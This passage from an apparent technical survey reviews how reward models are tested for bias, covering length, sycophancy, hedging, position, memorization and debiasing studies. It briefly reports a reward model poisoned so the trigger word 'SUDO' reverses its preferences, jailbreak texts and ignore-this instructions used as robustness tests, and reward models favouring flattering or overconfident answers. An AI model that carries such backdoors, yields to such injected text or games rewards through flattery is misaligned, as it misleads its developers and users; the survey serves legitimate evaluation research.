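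The first condition is doubtful when the feature is the length of real answers. If the rewriter adds facts whenever it lengthens an answer and deletes facts whenever it shortens one, the two rewritten versions still differ in facts, and further rewriting would not change that. Double rewriting removes the side effects that every rewrite has but not those specific to lengthening or shortening, so people still need to check the pairs.

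This matters for one of Reber and colleagues' more surprising conclusions, that length bias in reward models may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. They print eight randomly chosen answers to everyday questions, with scores from the reward model ArmoRM. On these eight, the estimated effect of length is 0.019 with single rewrites but only 0.002, indistinguishable from zero, with double rewrites. Most of the apparent effect came from GPT-4o tidying up casual writing.

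But the second rewrite may not have undone the first. One original answer lists the advantages of solid-state drives in bare phrases such as "smaller form factors available". GPT-4o lengthened it and then shortened it again, but the shortened version still explains that the drives come in smaller sizes and suit compact devices. If the two rewritten versions hardly differ in length, a small difference in score is to be expected. An evaluator who uses this method for length should report the word counts of both. In RM-Bench's style grid, FsfairX nearly always scored a detailed wrong answer above a short right one. That is also hard to reconcile with the idea that length bias is mostly an artefact, unless FsfairX was responding to the extra detail rather than the number of words.

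### Comparing the model's preferences with people's

An edit that changes only one feature can still make people think an answer is better, so Bharadwaj and colleagues had both people and models judge the same pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: length, structure (lists in place of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with and flattering the user) and vagueness (many general claims in place of a few specific ones). They used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, those for sycophancy stated an opinion, and those for vagueness were mostly about language-processing research, where a vague answer is clearly a fault. Following Reber and colleagues' method, GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to strengthen the feature, and then rewrote that version to undo the change. Three people judged each pair of answers, and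 the majority decided. The researchers also ran the pairs through four reward models, all trained on Skywork's preference data, and three general language models acting as judges.

Skew is the share of pairs in which the model favours the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration is the share in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. Averaged over the features, skew was above 60% and miscalibration was 39.4%.

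Models can strongly favour a feature and still mostly agree with people, so both the skew and the disagreement rate are needed. Models favoured the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, the highest skew that Bharadwaj and colleagues cite, but the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of these pairs, because people liked the lists too. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half the pairs, so reversing all their choices would have brought them closer to human judgement.

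When tested for sycophancy, the reward models favoured flattering answers about as often as people did, roughly half the time, but they disagreed with people on about 41% of pairs. Choosing at random would produce disagreement on 50% of pairs, so the reward models were only slightly better than chance at predicting which flattering answers people would like. The language models acting as judges favoured the flattering version more often than people did, in about 75 to 85% of pairs.

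Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how the amount of a feature correlates with the choice between two answers. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. People slightly tended to choose the answer with less of a feature, and the reward model moderately tended to choose the one with more. Neither correlation is large. Squaring them shows that the feature is associated with about 1% of the variation in people's choices and 13% in the reward model's.

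The human preference data are fairly noisy. With 100 pairs per feature, a miscalibration of 40% has a standard error of about five points, and the 60.1% skew that Bharadwaj and colleagues give for length is only just distinguishable from an even split. Their formula also counts a pair as a human vote for the plainer version unless a majority chose the other one. Participants could answer "tie", so the formula counts a model as miscalibrated when it favours the longer of two answers that people find equally good. Part of the 39.4% may come from such pairs.

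### Length, hedging, position and agreement

When a question has a known answer, researchers can test a reward model without human votes, because an edit that leaves the right answer right should never make it score below a wrong one. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests five reward models this way. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that leads RewardBench 2. The fourth is a Llama model from Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 project at the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

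The length test uses GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Each test item has a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words and a second correct answer that a language model padded to about 477 words. The wrong answer stays the same, so any change in accuracy comes from the change to the correct one.

| Reward model | Accuracy, short correct answer | Accuracy, padded correct answer | Accuracy lost to hedging | Agrees with user's wrong answer | Agrees with user's right answer |
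|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% | 89.3% |

DeBERTa can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when the two are about equally long, but it picks the correct answer 84% of the time when that answer is padded. This is the familiar bias toward long answers. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Padding the correct answer lowers AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy by 25 points, to near chance. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers overcorrecting when they curated training data to remove the preference for long answers.

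Across the answers in RewardBench 2, AllenAI-Llama-8B's scores have a rank correlation of +0.37 with length, which on its own suggests the opposite, that the model favours long answers. The two results come from different kinds of question, and the model may treat length differently in mathematics. But longer answers in RewardBench 2 also differ from shorter ones in many other ways, and the correlation doesn't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of length.

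A language model rewrote the padded answers, while the short answers and the wrong answers are first drafts, so the comparison includes any effect of rewriting itself. Fein and colleagues checked the short answers for correctness but describe no similar check on the padded ones. If padding sometimes introduced a mistake, part of the drop would come from the reward model correctly penalizing those mistakes.

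The hedging test uses a simpler edit, changing "The answer is 12" to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". Fein and colleagues object only when a hedged right answer scores below a confident wrong one, not when a reward model prefers the confident version of a right answer. Over four sets of questions, hedging the right answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On the mathematics problems, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged right answer above the confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time. It also scored the confident version of a wrong answer above the hedged version in more than 99% of cases. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

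To test the effect of position, the researchers moved the correct answer within the question's list of options without changing the answer itself. In a multiple-choice format, they measured each model's accuracy with the correct option at A, B, C and D. They summarise the deviations as 2 to 28%. In the full results, the standard deviation across the four positions ranges from 0.8 points, for Skywork-Llama-8B on general knowledge, to 27.7, for DeBERTa on mathematics. When the options were in an ordinary sentence, DeBERTa was more accurate with the correct one last, while the other models tended to be more accurate with it first. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy hardly changed with position in most subjects but differed by 24 points between first and last on mathematics, so a test on one subject can miss the effect entirely.

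To test how often reward models agree with the user, Fein and colleagues added the sentence "I think the answer is..." to the user's question. They kept only questions that the reward model got right without this sentence, so that agreement with a wrong suggestion couldn't be mistaken for reasonable uncertainty. The models then agreed with a wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. DeBERTa had the 63% rate, but probably not because of deference. It agreed with right suggestions only 60% of the time, so it switched to a wrong answer in 40% of cases even when the user suggested the right one. Any added sentence might have had the same effect. AllenAI-Llama-8B is a clearer case of deference, since it agreed with almost every right suggestion and with 58% of the wrong ones.

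Last, Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models' scores correlate with the styles of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they calculated how predictable an answer was to that model compared with the other nine. An answer that is unusually predictable to Qwen presumably reads like something Qwen would write. Ignoring their signs, the correlations between this measure and the reward models' scores on 4,800 answers averaged only about 0.1, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with some language models. These figures are weaker evidence of bias than the other tests because no answers were edited, and a language model whose style goes with high scores may simply write better answers.

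None of the five reward models is best on every measure. Skywork-Llama-8B has the highest RewardBench 2 score and the smallest change from padding, but it loses more accuracy to hedging than any other model except the smallest Skywork model. A developer would not have learned this from its aggregate score or its result on length.

### Edits that should leave the ranking alone

An evaluator can also make the same change to both answers in a preference pair. Putting quotation marks around both may reasonably lower their scores, because the marks look untidy, but it should not change which answer scores higher. This requirement is easier to defend than requiring the scores to stay the same, and *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests it by applying 28 transformations to the pairs in RewardBench.

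The transformations fall into three classes:

- **Controlled transformations** follow a fixed template. Examples are adding spaces around punctuation, appending a random web link, or placing the chosen answer in the prompt with an instruction to ignore it.
- **Naturalistic transformations** imitate everyday noise. They include paraphrases by a language model, translation into Spanish and back, typos, and text that has gone through speech synthesis and speech recognition.
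- **Domain-targeted transformations** apply to code, mathematics or safety. For code, one of them renames variables and strips out spaces, which leaves the program working but makes it ugly. Another adds the comment "# bad" to each line of the correct program and "# good" to each line of the faulty one. For safety prompts, Wu and colleagues added well-known jailbreak texts.

They tested ten of the top models on RewardBench, seven with a scalar head and three generative. All ten lost accuracy, often falling below 50%, which is worse than chance and means that the edit draws the model towards the wrong answer. These below-chance results came mostly from the more adversarial edits, but the naturalistic ones also caused large drops. Of the seven scalar-head models, the one with the highest accuracy on the original pairs no longer ranked first after 18 of the 28 transformations.

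In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct answer is boxed and the wrong one has an "# Answer" heading, so a model can pick the correct answer from format alone. One edit tests for this by swapping the two formats. One model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73% after the swap, so it must have changed from right to wrong on at least 22% of the pairs. It must also have been right in both formats on at least 68%, so its original score reflected mathematical judgement as well as format.

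Wu and colleagues also trained two reward models on the same data, one in the usual way and one with a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. The usual model was more accurate on the original Chat pairs (93.6% against 90.5%) but less accurate on the transformed pairs (78.3% against 82.6%), so a developer choosing between them by RewardBench accuracy would have picked the less stable one.

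Some edits in the benchmark may change the ranking. Wu and colleagues manually checked only a small number of paraphrases. Another transformation deletes one random word from each text, and if that word is "not", the correct answer may become a wrong one. The template-based edits don't have this problem, so a large drop on those is more convincing evidence.

### Turning score shifts into a statistical test

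Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change when an edit shrinks a model's preference for the chosen answer without reversing it. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measures this shrinkage and tests whether it is larger than chance would explain.

They call the Bradley–Terry probability that the reward model gives to the chosen answer its confidence. For each pair $i$, they calculate the confidence before the edit, $M_i$, and after it, $M_i'$. The effect size is the average of the differences $\Delta M_i = M_i - M_i'$ divided by their standard deviation.

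Suppose a model's confidence on four pairs falls from 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.65 to 0.80, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.55. It still gets all four right, so its accuracy stays at 100%. The drops are 0.10, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.10. Dividing their average, 0.10, by their standard deviation, 0.041, gives an effect size of about 2.4.

Zang and colleagues use a permutation test to check whether such a fall could be luck. If the edit made no difference, each difference between the confidences before and after it could just as well have had the opposite sign. With four pairs there are 16 ways to assign the signs, and only one of them, with all four positive, gives a result as strong as the one observed. The p-value is therefore 1/16, or about 0.06, which is too high to be significant at the usual 5% level. If confidence fell in all of ten pairs, the p-value would be 1/1,024. For larger sets, a program tries a random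 sample of sign assignments. A model is considered unsuitable for a kind of edit only if the fall is both statistically significant and larger than a margin the evaluator set beforehand.

Zang and colleagues tried ten edits on each of 26 reward models, so, like Ravuru and Srivastava, they correct for multiple testing. They adapt the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it declares significant. With ten tests, the basic procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.005, the next smallest with 0.010 and so on up to 0.050. It then finds the largest p-value that falls within its threshold, and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. Their version loosens the thresholds for groups of edits in which real weaknesses seem common.

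Five of the edits add noise to the prompt, such as typos or a random username. The other five change the answers by using synonyms, lengthening them, adding Markdown, translating them, or both translating and expanding them. On the chat part of RM-Bench, Zang and colleagues report that 21 of the 26 models failed. The markers in their results show at least one significant loss of confidence for 22 models, and losses under both kinds of edit for 15. Translation caused a significant loss in 22 models, and synonyms caused one in 20. The models were much steadier on mathematics and code.

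A tiny but uniform fall in confidence can produce a large effect size, because the effect size divides by the spread of the differences. If every confidence dropped by about 0.01 with a spread of 0.005, the effect size would be 2, though no user of the model would notice the drop. Confidence also depends on the scale of the scores, so two models that rank all answers identically can get different results. It's therefore safer to use the method to find which edits disturb one model than to rank models against each other. The test is also one-sided, so it doesn't detect edits that make a model more confident. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B became more confident when the answers gained length or Markdown, which would also matter to an evaluator looking for reliance on style.

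Zang and colleagues then used each of ten of the reward models to train two policies, one on clean prompts and one with the edits mixed in, and had GPT-4o compare the results. The more vulnerable the reward model, the worse the policy trained with edits did against the one trained on clean prompts (rank correlation −0.88). But they chose five models with low risk and five with high risk, and leaving out the middle of the range makes the correlation look stronger than it would be across all 26.

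### Searching for a wording that flips the choice

The tests so far apply an edit chosen in advance and measure its effect. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), from a project at ETH Zürich, instead searches for edits that change which response the model prefers. It calls a reward model unstable on a pair if the model ranks the pair correctly, but some edit would reverse the model's ranking without changing people's ranking.

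One kind of search uses the reward model's gradients to find the words that affect its score most. GPT-4o then replaces those words with synonyms, and the search repeats until the ranking flips. A second adds a warning to the better answer that it may be harmful, and a note to the worse answer that it is helpful and safe. In the third, the reward model has a backdoor because someone has poisoned a tenth of its training data so that the word "SUDO" in the prompt reverses its preferences.

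A successful search proves that a weakness exists but doesn't show how often ordinary text would trigger it. The unprotected models have 100% accuracy on the original pairs and 0% on the edited ones because the experiment includes only pairs that the model got right before the edit and wrong after it. The 0% therefore doesn't measure how often the models fail.

Some of the edits may also change quality. In one example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The original good answer first says that alcohol seems to be a way of calming down under stress. The reworded one opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol the user's "go-to for unwinding". The advice is much the same, but a reader could reasonably find the second version less caring, so a lower score for it isn't clearly an error.

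Unlike the other tests, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* examines the model's internal activity. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses this activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It then tests how well a classifier can tell edited pairs from original ones. For Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model and paraphrased answers about harmlessness, the classifier was right 50.9% of the time using the raw activity, no better than guessing, and 94.6% of the time using the autoencoder's features. The paper attributes the preference flips to a small set of "unstable features", which help predict preferences in the training data but shift sharply when the wording changes.

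The classifier's success doesn't fully establish that explanation. It was tested on paraphrases that flipped the ranking against unedited text, and GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, so the features could partly reflect GPT-4o's writing style. Comparing paraphrases that flipped the ranking with ones that didn't would separate the two explanations.

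## Finding out what a reward model took from its training data

Editing an answer shows which features a reward model responds to, but not how it came to respond to them. Developers who train their own reward models can investigate this by changing the training data and measuring how the scores change.

Most researchers start by setting aside a random tenth of the preference pairs, training on the rest and measuring accuracy on the held-out tenth. This can detect a model that has only memorized its training pairs, but not one that has learned a quirk of the dataset, because a random split leaves the quirk in both parts.

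### Why a held-out split can mislead

Suppose 20 language models wrote the answers in a dataset, and annotators usually preferred the ones from a model that opens every answer with "Certainly!". A reward model that rewards this word will do well on the held-out pairs and badly on answers from other sources. Similarly, if one person labelled 200 pairs and a random 10% of the dataset is held out, about 180 of those pairs are used for training, and the reward model can use what it learned about that person's taste on the other 20.

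Developers can guard against both by splitting the data differently. If they put all of a person's pairs on the same side of the split, the test measures accuracy on new people. If they leave every pair with an answer from, say, five of the 20 language models out of training, they can use the pairs in which both answers come from those five to test the reward model on unfamiliar language models. For a fair comparison, they can test a second reward model trained after removing the same number of pairs at random, since a smaller training set lowers accuracy by itself.

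Testing on a different dataset changes the annotators, the answers and the prompts together. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, did this with three datasets on helpfulness and three on harmlessness. They were studying weak-to-strong training, in which a small reward model labels the pairs that a larger one learns from. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the larger model was on average 1.0 point less accurate than one trained on the dataset's own labels. On the other datasets, it was 6.4 points less accurate than models trained on those datasets' own labels. Le and colleagues attribute about 1.2 of those points to the small model's labels. The remaining 5.2 points come from the change of dataset, and a model trained on the original labels would lose them too.

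A drop of this kind doesn't prove that the model learned shortcuts. As Le and colleagues acknowledge, their datasets differ in prompts, answer styles, instructions to annotators and ideas of what a good answer is. A model that correctly learned what one group of annotators wanted will lose accuracy when tested on the choices of a group that wanted something else. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) found that accuracy also depended partly on how well the training pairs covered the comparisons in the test. Its experiment used a simple scoring layer trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested on one of them.

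A public benchmark can also work like a held-out split. Some training sets, for example, come from Chatbot Arena, the source of PPE's human votes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists benchmark scores for reward models trained on different preference datasets:

| Training data | PPE, human votes | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 Arena votes | 69.4 | 52.2 | 58.4 |
| A mixture made for the open OLMo 2 models | 63.1 | 66.7 | 71.4 |

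The model trained on Arena data leads by six points on Arena votes and trails by 13 to 15 points elsewhere. It may have learned what Arena's users like, which would be a success if those users are the target. It may also have learned to recognise the language models that tend to win there. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Measuring memorization

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such shortcuts by training the same reward model many times on different parts of a dataset. Their measure, counterfactual memorization, is roughly a model's accuracy on a pair when the pair was in its training data, minus its accuracy when the pair was not. In place of right or wrong, they use the Bradley–Terry probability that the model gives to the chosen answer, averaged over training runs:

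$$\text{CM} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[P(y_{\text{chosen}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}}) \mid \text{pair in training}\right]}_{\text{TM, training memorization}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[P(y_{\text{chosen}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}}) \mid \text{pair held out}\right]}_{\text{TG, test generalization}}$$

They trained 25 reward models on each dataset. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of the models and held out from the other five. Suppose a user asked a yes-or-no question and preferred a one-word answer to a long paragraph. The 20 models that trained on this pair give the short answer an average probability of 0.90. The other five all give it less than 0.5, with an average of 0.35. The pair's counterfactual memorization is the difference, 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. Models that never saw the pair tend to get it wrong, so the ones that get it right probably memorized it.

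The difference alone can be ambiguous. A pair with 0.97 in training and 0.92 held out has a difference of 0.05, and so does a pair with 0.30 and 0.25, but the first is easy for the models and they never learn the second. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore analyse the training and held-out values as well as the difference.

The preference pairs came from two datasets in which people chatted with language models and judged the answers. PRISM has about 57,900 pairs from 1,400 users, who rated answers on a scale from 1 to 100. In the first turn of each conversation, the answers came from a pool of 21 language models. Community Alignment supplied about 137,000 pairs in English from 770 users in India and the United States, and a single language model wrote all its answers. Each user's pairs were held out together, so the held-out figures measure accuracy on new users.

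To find out what the memorized pairs had in common, the researchers measured 84 features of each answer, including its length, emotion and politeness, and whether it complied with the request or flattered the user. They added the datasets' own information about users and answers. They then used a small neural network to predict each pair's training and held-out probabilities from the differences between its chosen and rejected answers. On pairs set aside for testing, the network explained 56% of the variation in training probabilities for PRISM and 63% for Community Alignment. For held-out probabilities, it explained 52% for PRISM and 38% for Community Alignment.

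Verhoeven and colleagues divided each prediction into contributions from the separate features, using a method called SHAP. The contributions for a pair add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction. The table gives the average size of the contribution from several groups of features, ignoring its sign:

| Feature group | PRISM, in training | PRISM, held out | Community, in training | Community, held out |
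|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which language model wrote the answers | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| How strongly people preferred the chosen answer | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Information about the user | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

### What the models memorized

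After training on PRISM, the models did better on training pairs when the user's ratings of the two answers were further apart. On held-out pairs, the rating gap made little difference except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorize the wrong pairs. Ideally, a reward model would learn general rules that cover the obvious pairs and memorize only the close or controversial ones.

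Part of the PRISM result may come from the training method. The loss included a term based on the size of the user's rating gap. Llama 2's developers used the same kind of term and found that it improved accuracy on clearly different answers but reduced it on similar ones. But the Community Alignment models were trained without this term and showed the same pattern, though the researchers had to estimate preference strength from the choices of different users. Close pairs may also be harder to memorize because their labels are less consistent. The flat held-out result is more troubling than the memorization, because a model that had learned what people like should predict their strongest preferences most accurately.

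In the PRISM dataset, the strongest predictor of memorization was which language model had written each answer. The reward models ranked the 21 language models in nearly the same order as the users did. When a user preferred an answer from an unpopular model, the reward models did somewhat worse if they had trained on the pair and much worse if they hadn't.

This cue is partly valid, because popular language models often write better answers. But a reward model that relies on it will score a good answer from a weak model too low, and the cue can't help it rank answers that all come from a single policy, as in best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. An evaluator can check for this reliance by reporting accuracy separately for pairs in which the same language model wrote both answers.

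In the Community Alignment dataset, the models did much worse on held-out pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics. Nearly all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave, which the dataset's creators ran to include more people with less education. The researchers conclude that the reward models memorized this group's choices, identifying its members from the prompts and preferences. Education and recruitment wave almost coincide, so their effects can't be separated in this data. These users may also have different tastes, which a model trained mostly on other people would get wrong.

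Length and complexity contributed more than twice as much to the reward models' predictions on held-out PRISM pairs as on training pairs. On new pairs, the models tended to score the longer, more complex answer higher. They correctly ranked the exceptions, where users preferred the shorter, simpler answer, mainly by memorizing them. Similarly, the models readily gave higher scores to answers that did what the user asked, but had to memorize the cases where users preferred a refusal.

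A separate analysis of PRISM supports this. Verhoeven and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to describe how the answers differed without choosing the features in advance. In the most heavily memorized pairs, the chosen answers were typically short, sometimes a single word. The chosen answers were long, neutral and compliant in pairs that the models got right whether or not they had trained on them.

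These results come from a small model with one billion parameters. The researchers repeated the PRISM experiment with a three-billion-parameter model and ten training runs, and found closely matching memorization scores and the same important features. Much larger reward models may still behave differently. To study memorization, the researchers trained for three passes through the data, although held-out accuracy was highest after one pass and then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. A developer who stopped earlier would probably see less memorization.

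The individual scores are noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs. Because a user's pairs were held out together, a high score can also reflect what the model learned from that person's other conversations. The regression finds only associations, so it can't separate the effect of length from the effects of other features that tend to go with it.

### How length came to dominate

An earlier study, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), found a similar pattern by following reward models during training. It used three datasets: WebGPT (questions answered from web sources), Stack (technical questions from Stack Exchange) and RLCD (synthetic conversations). The longer answer was the chosen one in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs respectively. Despite these modest imbalances, the trained reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 among answers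 to the same prompt.

To explain the difference, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the scores each reward model gave the two answers in every training pair. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model learned little from them. People had mostly chosen the longer answer in the pairs the model got right by a wide margin, and the shorter answer in those it got wrong by a wide margin. A minority of easy pairs in which people chose the longer answer thus seems to have had a disproportionate effect on training.

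The researchers then trained policies with PPO using a reward that depended only on how close an answer was to a target length. Language models acting as judges compared the results with the starting policy:

| Dataset | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with the length reward | Share of the learned reward's gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 2% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 53% |
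| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 27% |

The last column compares answers of similar length from before and after training with the learned reward. With length matched this way, almost none of the increase in reward remained on WebGPT.

Even if the judges favoured long answers, that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy produced longer text than training on the length reward did, but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons, respectively. Training on length under a KL penalty must have changed the answers in other ways that the judges liked. A win over the starting policy is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned much about quality, unless the comparison also includes a policy trained on a simple rule.

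These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and not every later reward model has the same bias. The newer ones that Fein and colleagues tested on mathematics problems penalized padding.

### Mixing datasets

If a shortcut works in only one dataset, adding another should make it less useful. Malik and colleagues compared the two datasets they used for their own reward models, separately and combined. The Tulu set has 270,000 pairs and the Skywork set about 80,000. The table averages their published RewardBench 2 results over five base models with seven or eight billion parameters:

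| Subset | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 72.8 | 61.9 | 74.8 |
| Precise instruction following | 36.1 | 37.1 | 41.3 |
| Math | 63.2 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| Safety | 81.9 | 88.7 | 86.3 |
| Focus | 73.7 | 89.0 | 86.3 |
| Ties | 57.6 | 59.9 | 70.3 |
| **Average** | **64.2** | **66.6** | **70.3** |

The Tulu data help most with Factuality, and the Skywork data with Safety and Focus. Training on both gives the best average for every base model, although it scores two to three points lower on Safety and Focus than training on the Skywork data alone. It makes up for this mainly on Factuality and Ties. Much of the gain on Ties comes from one base model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, whose score rises from 56.0 with the Skywork data to 87.6 with both.

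The reward models learned something useful for the benchmark from each dataset, but these figures don't establish whether it was a preference or a cue. GPT-4o labelled the Tulu pairs and, together with Claude, the Factuality subset, so some of Tulu's 11-point advantage on that subset could come from learning GPT-4o's judgments. Skywork's advantage on Focus, where long answers are usually wrong, could come from a weaker bias towards long answers. Its data include OffsetBias, which was made to counter biases in evaluators.

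The mixture is also larger than either dataset. Malik and colleagues found that training on only part of a dataset lowered accuracy, so some of the gain may come from size rather than variety. Comparing the Skywork set with a mixture cut down to 80,000 pairs would separate the effects of size and variety. Each published result is the best of several runs with different settings, which favours whichever combination was tried the most times.

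Even a fair gain from mixing datasets wouldn't prove that the shortcuts are gone. Prompts often differ enough between datasets for a reward model to distinguish them, so it could learn a different shortcut for each. To rule this out, a developer can repeat the counterfactual edits on prompts from both datasets and from a third that wasn't used in training.

### What comes from the base model

Some of a reward model's behaviour comes from its base model rather than from preference data. The Math scores above hardly depend on the dataset, but with Skywork data they range from 57.9 to 71.6 depending on the base model. Qwen, which is itself strong at mathematics, scores highest. When Malik and colleagues trained on the mixture, the average score was 64.9 starting from Llama 3.1 8B before its instruction training and 72.8 starting from the same model after it. That difference is larger than the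 gain from mixing datasets, so a comparison of training data is only informative if the base model stays the same.

Malik and colleagues also found that reward models tend to favor the answers of their own base model. They had reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Each group ranked its own family's answers somewhat higher than the other groups did. Differences in quality can't explain this, because all the groups ranked the same answers. Training on Tulu data, which include answers from a Tulu model, added to the preference for Tulu's answers. But reward models with the same training data still favored the answers of their own base model.

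A benchmark whose good answers come mostly from one family of language models therefore favours reward models built on that family. Malik and colleagues took answers from 20 language models partly for this reason. The relation between a reward model's base model and the policy also affects the result of PPO.

A reward model's values can also depend on the pretrained model it was built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier comparison of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, the Llama-based ones ranked words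 about achievement higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data. The difference shrank early in training but levelled off about a third of the way through. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs, and even then a similar difference remained between Qwen and the other two families. This result gives developers a reason to train reward models from at least two base models before attributing a preference to the annotators, although one-word answers are an unusual test and these reward models had only two or three billion parameters.

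### Probing for separate preferences

Accuracy on pairs doesn't show which aspects of quality a reward model can distinguish. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built MRMBench to test six of them: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. With the reward model frozen, they train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a human label such as "harmful" or "harmless" from the internal numbers that the model's final layer turns into a score. They then test the probe on about 1,000 new answers. The benchmark's Easy version has two labels for each aspect, and the Hard version has three.

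No reward model ranked near the top on all six aspects. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B had the best Easy average, 79.6%, and got 90.9% on harmlessness. RM-Gemma-2B got 54.5% on harmlessness, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

Some of the other scores are hard to interpret. On the Easy complexity test, five of the 16 listed models got exactly 90.9%, and four more were within 0.2 points. This would happen if about 91% of the test answers had the same label and the probes nearly always predicted it. On the Hard coherence test, several models scored around 20%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, so those probes probably failed to learn the task. An evaluator should compare every probe's accuracy with the share of test answers with the most common label.

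Wang, Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 pairs and used each to train a policy with PPO. For all six aspects, probe accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the policy's win rate. But the reward models differed in size and amount of training data, which could improve every aspect together, so the result doesn't show that a particular probe predicts a particular improvement.

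A successful probe shows that the reward model contains the information, but not that the score depends on it. A model could represent verbosity accurately and give it no weight, or it could score verbose responses higher. Counterfactual pairs, in which the two responses differ only in verbosity, can show whether verbosity changes the score.

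## How debiasing methods work and how they are tested

Developers who find a bias in a reward model can correct its scores, change its training data or training method, or edit its internals. They then need to show that the bias has shrunk and that the model still judges quality as well as before.

### Correcting the score

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for every character in the answer:

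$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.001\,|y|,$$

where $|y|$ is the number of characters. An answer of 1,500 characters then loses one point more than an answer of 500. If a reward model's scores for two answers usually differ by 0.2, this penalty decides most comparisons. If they usually differ by 20, it decides almost none. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, found both problems. The penalty changed no choices at all in some models that strongly favoured long answers, and it made others favour short ones.

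Their own method adapts to each model. It assumes that the score is the sum of a corrected score and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(|y|).$$

Locally weighted regression estimates $b$ at a given length by fitting a straight line to the scores of answers of similar length, giving the most weight to the closest lengths. If answers of about 1,500 characters average 2.4 and answers of about 500 characters average 1.6, the method subtracts 0.8 from the longer answer's lead over the shorter one. It needs no labels or retraining, and it processes 300,000 scored answers in 30 seconds.

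The regression's weakness is that it assumes long answers are no better on average than short ones. If they are better, it removes the difference in quality along with the bias.

Across 33 reward models on RewardBench, the rank correlation between score and length averaged 0.29 in absolute value. The fixed penalty lowered it to 0.21 and the regression to 0.02. When Huang and colleagues applied the penalty and then the regression, accuracy rose by an average of 3.11 points. A straight-line fit should completely remove a straight-line penalty applied before it, so any advantage of the combination over the regression alone must come from the settings or the implementation. RewardBench also suits length correction, because the better answer is the shorter one in most of its pairs.

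### Changing the data

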